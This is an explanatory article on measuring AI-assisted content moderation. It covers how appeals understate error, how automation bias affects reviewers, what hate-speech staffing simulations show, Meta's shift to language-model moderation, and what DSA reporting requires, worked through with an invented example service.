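Moderators on large platforms handle 600 to 800 items a day, according to a figure cited in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). Over an eight-hour shift, that leaves 36 to 48 seconds per item. At this rate, the invented service would need 15 to 20 reviewers a day to check all its flags.

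The service also has to decide whether to remove flagged messages before a reviewer sees them. Removing them hides 4,000 messages that break no rules until a reviewer restores them, but leaving them up means people can read 8,000 violations in the meantime.

A reviewer can usually change only the decision in front of them. Someone who restores fifty messages because the classifier misread the same word will see the word again tomorrow, unless they can report the pattern to a person who controls the threshold, the training data or the rules. Such patterns are easier to find later if the service records more than the verdict. A useful record would include:

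- how the message reached the reviewer;
- the model version, the score and the threshold;
- what the reviewer could see, including any highlights;
- whether the reviewer reached a judgement before seeing the classifier's answer;
- the verdict, and the rule it relied on.

It is easy to forget to record how a message came to be reviewed. Without that information, the service can't separate appeals from routine checks, and the two groups contain very different shares of mistakes.

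### Mistakes that never reach a reviewer

Suppose the service's reviewers check every flagged message and are always right. They restore all 4,000 innocent messages, so every message that stays removed is a real violation. Recall is still 80%, because the classifier didn't flag the other 2,000 violations and the reviewers never saw them.

The table shows which mistakes each source of cases would reveal in a day if 5% of wrongly flagged users appealed, nobody else appealed, and users reported a tenth of the missed violations.

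| Source of cases | Wrong flags found | Missed violations found |
|---|---|---|
| Every flagged message | 4,000 | 0 |
| Appeals | 200 | 0 |
| User reports | 0 | 200 |
| 1,000 random unflagged messages | 0 | about 2 |

Of the sources in the table, the random sample turns up the fewest mistakes, but it is the only one the service can use to estimate how many violations it misses. User reports turn up a hundred times as many mistakes, but nobody knows what share of the total they represent.

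Appeals are just as misleading about wrong flags. If all 200 appeals succeed, the service overturns 200 of its 12,000 flags, or 1.7%, although 33% of the flags were wrong. In general,

overturned share of flags = (1 − precision) × share of wrongly flagged users who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

The service can lower the overturned share without improving the classifier. If it hides the appeal form so that only 2.5% of wrongly flagged users find it, the share falls to 0.8%.

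Dividing overturned decisions by appeals doesn't give the true error rate either. Suppose 2% of the people who really broke the rules also appeal, and all of them lose. That adds 160 appeals, so the service overturns 200 of 360, or 56%. The same classifier on the same day therefore has a measured "error rate" of 1.7% or 56%, depending on the denominator, when the true rate is 33%.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. If the classifier wrongly flags 400 messages a day in each of two languages, but users appeal 5% of the time in one and 1% in the other, the service will overturn 20 decisions in the first language and 4 in the second. Judged by overturned decisions, the classifier will appear to make one-fifth as many mistakes in the language whose speakers have more trouble appealing.

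Appeal decisions can also become training data. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta's moderation language models were trained partly on human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Those decisions are probably more careful than routine ones, but they give a model few examples of the kinds of mistakes that people tend not to appeal.

### When reviewers see the classifier's answer

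The calculations so far assume perfect reviewers, but real reviewers make mistakes, and the classifier's answer influences their decisions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance that comes from believing the system is superior is often called automation bias.

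The final decision alone doesn't reveal whether advice changed anyone's mind, since a person who accepts a wrong answer might have reached it anyway. Many experiments therefore ask people to decide once on their own and again after seeing the advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe two measures for such experiments:

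relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the correct advice / cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps a correct answer / cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Both measures are 1 for a person who always knows when to follow the classifier. Suppose the invented service's reviewers would judge 90% of flagged messages correctly on their own, and that both measures are 0.75 for them.

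| Per day | Reviewers don't know about the flag | Reviewers know |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed, out of 8,000 | 7,200 | 7,800 |
| Innocent messages removed, out of 4,000 | 400 | 1,300 |
| Share of flags that reviewers confirm | 63% | 76% |

When reviewers know about the flag, they remove 600 more violations but also 900 more innocent messages. Whether that is worth it depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. But the second column is clearly worse evidence about the classifier. Reviewers appear to confirm a precision of 76%, when the true figure is 67%, because some deferred to the classifier they were supposed to check.

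If the queue contains only flagged messages, reviewers can infer the classifier's decision even when its score is hidden, so the service has to mix in unflagged messages, as in an audit.

There is little evidence on professional moderators. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions and their judgements came to match the AI's closely, and it notes that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Experienced moderators may be better than novices at resisting bad suggestions, or they may have learned to agree with the classifier to get through the queue faster.

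### Whether highlights and practice help

Experiments give little reason to count on explanations to help reviewers notice when the classifier is wrong. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, explanations and other interventions made reliance more appropriate in 7, made it less appropriate in 5, and had no clear effect in 6. These counts don't account for the size of the effects or of the studies.

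In the experiment closest to the moderator's situation, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024, *To Err Is AI!*) asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed at the hotel. Participants first decided alone, then saw a BERT model's answer, with the ten words LIME ranked highest shown in colour, and decided again.

Some participants had practised on eight other reviews beforehand. They corrected the highlights, said whether the model's answer was right, and received feedback. The model was wrong on half of these reviews, so that participants would learn to question both its answers and its explanations. He et al. expected the practice to make people more selective about when to rely on the model, but participants relied on it less without getting better at telling good advice from bad, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses so early.

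In moderation, this would mean that reviewers restore more violations as well as more innocent messages. The experiment doesn't show whether the highlights helped, because every participant saw them.

Casolin and colleagues gave 274 participants the AI's answer either alone or with an explanation that showed the important features, similar examples, or both. None of the explanations improved any form of reliance. Those that contained examples were associated with greater reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret.

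Other researchers have found conditions in which explanations help. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the consequences of getting it wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and people used them more when they were paid more for accuracy. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations based on important features helped people accept correct advice but did not significantly affect whether they resisted wrong advice.

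If this carries over to moderation, highlights would help more with the 8,000 correct flags than with the 4,000 wrong ones. It also suggests why a highlighted word is often little help to a moderator with 40 seconds. The word shows what may have influenced the classifier, but the moderator still has to decide whether the message breaks a rule. An explanation that names the rule and the passage that supposedly breaks it would probably be quicker to check. Tonneau and colleagues cite work by Calabrese and colleagues in which structured explanations made social media moderators faster, though faster decisions aren't necessarily better.

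### The cost of higher recall

Human review can find violations the classifier missed if reviewers also check some unflagged messages. In the earlier example, 1,700 of the 2,000 missed violations were among the 48,000 unflagged messages that scored close to the threshold. Checking those messages as well would raise recall from 80% to 97%, but at 100 messages an hour each, it would take 60 reviewers in addition to the 15 who check the flags.

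Real classifiers may rank messages much less well than that. In the *NAIJAHATE* study of Nigerian Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how many tweets people would have to review, starting with the highest scores, to find a given share of the hateful ones. Their classifier was trained on Nigerian tweets and was far better at this task than general classifiers.

| Share of tweets reviewed | Tweets per day | Recall |
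|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,200 | 60% |
| 10% | 92,000 | 76% |

About 0.16% of the tweets were hateful, or some 1,500 a day. Reviewers would therefore find about 900 of them in the first 9,200 tweets they read, or roughly one in ten, and about 240 in the next 82,800, or one in 345. The first batch would take about 12 full-time reviewers, each reading 100 tweets an hour, and the second would take about 100 more.

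These recall figures are rough because the random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets. The 95% interval for the 60% figure is about 45% to 72%, and the gap between 60% and 76% is about eight tweets. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer recognises every hateful tweet.

#### Staffing in eight languages

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau and colleagues extend the HateDay sample to 540,000 tweets and ask how much hate speech Twitter's reported workforce could have handled. Five months after posting, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, and that figure includes tweets that users had deleted themselves.

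No classifier in the study was accurate enough to remove hate speech automatically without either missing much of it or removing many harmless tweets. But the best ones ranked it fairly well, with about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. The researchers therefore simulated a system in which AI chooses what people review:

1. The best available classifier for each language gives every tweet a score.
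2. The system multiplies the score by log(1 + *e*), where *e* is the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. Tweets that are spreading move up the list.
3. Three moderators independently review each tweet from the top of the list down, at 100 tweets an hour each, until their working day ends.

The main outcome was the share of engagement with hateful tweets that moderation would prevent. With the staff Twitter reported, this share averaged 24.5% across the six languages with staffing figures. The reduction was meaningful in English, French and German but almost zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. About 1,000 moderators would have achieved a large reduction in German, while Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many for a similar result.

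Poor classifiers explain only part of the difference between languages. The best classifier for Arabic had an average precision of 0.08, compared with 0.12 for German. The best one for Spanish reached 0.28, but there were nearly ten times as many tweets in Spanish as in German, and Twitter had not assigned moderators in proportion to the number of tweets.

Costs depend heavily on the goal and on how many people check each tweet. The table covers all eight languages and gives costs as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue, which was $5.08 billion.

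| Goal | Three reviewers per tweet | One reviewer per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets | 21,665 moderators, 7.9% of revenue | 7,222 moderators, 2.6% of revenue |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 26,654 moderators, 16.6% of revenue | 8,885 moderators, 5.5% of revenue |

Preventing engagement is cheaper because little of the hate speech attracts any. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement in the first ten minutes, and the top 11% accounted for 80% of all engagement. But engagement is an imperfect measure of harm, because it misses an abusive reply that only its target reads and nobody likes or shares.

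Tonneau and colleagues conclude that large reductions are affordable and that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money. Their estimate is cautious in assuming three reviewers per tweet, since many platforms use one or none. Other assumptions favor their conclusion. The simulation ranks tweets by the same early engagement that it then counts as prevented, whereas a real service would have to predict which tweets will spread. It also assumes that reviewers remove every hateful tweet they see, although the study's annotators agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50). The costs exclude training, management and infrastructure.

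To copy the system, a service would also need a replacement for Perspective API, which ranked tweets best in all eight languages but is about to close.

### Meta's figures and its employees' complaints

Meta is shifting moderation decisions from people to AI. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* relays a Financial Times report that language models have replaced about half of human review requests, and that Meta plans to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

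In March, Meta published early results from its new systems. In one test, they found twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) repeats broader figures that Meta gave the Guardian in November. On average, Meta said, the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and find 10% more actual violations.

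Employees quoted in the same Guardian report gave a different account. They said that the AI handles nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, that it takes down posts it shouldn't, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. In the passage quoted by Heer (2026) in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

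Both accounts could be true. Suppose AI makes 25% fewer mistakes than people in the languages that account for 80% of decisions, and 35% more in the rest. If people are equally accurate in all the languages, AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but employees who work on the smaller languages see a clear decline. The number of wrongful removals can also rise while the error rate falls. If each removal is 13% less likely to be wrong but the system removes 20% more posts, it wrongly removes 4% more posts.

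The employees' evidence is also selective, because they hear about cases that users or colleagues escalate. Those cases can reveal a serious type of failure but not how common it is.

#### What Meta already publishes

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one in eleven removals on Facebook was a mistake. Meta has also reported its mistakes as a share of all content, which makes them look much rarer. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted in that quarter. That limit would still allow up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. By the same measure, the invented service wrongly flags 0.4% of messages, although a third of its flags are wrong.

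Meta's *Precision* explains that people label samples of content the company has acted on. Sometimes two people label an item, and a third settles any disagreement. This is a sound way to estimate precision, and much better than counting successful appeals. But the estimate combines human and automated decisions, so it can't show which are more accurate. The samples also contain no missed violations.

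Meta separately estimates the prevalence of violating content, and those estimates depend on the people who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an apparent rise in the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which the company attributes to changes in reviewer training and workflows. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models remove content and measure what remains, the estimates will not include violations that both miss.

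#### Data that would settle the dispute

To compare the AI with human reviewers, Meta would need to do the following:

1. Draw a random sample of posts from one period, including posts that neither the AI nor a person has acted on, with extra posts from smaller languages.
2. Have the AI and ordinary reviewers decide every post separately, under normal working conditions.
3. Have experts who don't know either decision label the posts according to the written rules.
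4. Publish wrongful removals and missed violations separately for each language and rule, as counts and rates with confidence intervals.

The samples would have to be large. If 9% of human reviewers' removals are wrong, 13% fewer mistakes would give the classifier an error rate of 7.8%. Distinguishing those two rates reliably takes about 8,800 labelled removals each from the reviewers and the classifier, in every language for which Meta wants to make the claim. Having both judge the same posts would reduce that number.

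Checking the claim about appeals requires different data: how many people appealed before and after the change, how long they waited, and how often they won. A random sample of removals that nobody appealed would show how many mistakes the appeals process leaves in place.

Outsiders can't do this analysis with the published figures. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, has called for independent oversight and for the data needed to assess performance. According to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board has had early access to Meta's new system, but that access is confidential.

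### When review makes a weak classifier look safe

A promise that a person checks every removal can persuade a regulator or manager to accept a classifier they would otherwise reject. In the example above, however, reviewers who know about the flags still remove 1,300 innocent messages a day, and nobody looks for the 2,000 missed violations. The promise can also let the service blame the reviewer when a wrongful removal becomes public, even if that person had 40 seconds, saw one line of the conversation and had no say over the threshold.

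These problems could be blamed on badly designed review. A service can give reviewers more time and context, ask for their judgement before showing them the classifier's answer, and make sure that overruling the classifier doesn't count against them. This defence of human review is reasonable as long as the service tests whether the changes work.

The service can test its reviewers by putting messages with known answers into their normal queue. Suppose it inserts 200 innocent messages marked as flagged, and reviewers restore 135 of them. They catch about 68% of wrong flags, with a 95% interval from 61% to 74%. The service should insert real violations as well, since reviewers who restored everything would catch 100% of wrong flags. If the results are poor, human review is not a good reason to keep using the classifier.

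### What penalties and reporting duties achieve

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report error rates, but these can still mislead. If a service reported only that 1.7% of its flags were overturned, the figure would be true, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about the classifier's error rate. A useful report would include which decisions the service sampled, who labelled them and whether the sample included content that the classifier let through.

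Reporting requirements have already made some outside checks possible. Tonneau and colleagues took their staffing figures from a report that X, formerly Twitter, had to publish under the Act. The figures show how many moderators worked in each language, but not how accurate their decisions were.

Fines can be large compared with the cost of moderation. The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of global annual turnover, and Britain's Online Safety Act up to 10%. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in English, worldwide, would have cost Twitter about 1.3% of its revenue. A company will compare that cost with the fine it expects, which may be far below the maximum. The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, in December 2025, was €120 million against X for breaching transparency obligations.

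Germany's earlier Network Enforcement Act allowed fines of up to €50 million for systematically failing to remove illegal content. It was in force when people posted the tweets in the study, but the removal rate was no higher for German hate speech than for hate speech in languages without a comparable law. Tonneau and colleagues suggest this may be because authorities had fined companies for reporting and procedural failures rather than for leaving illegal posts online.
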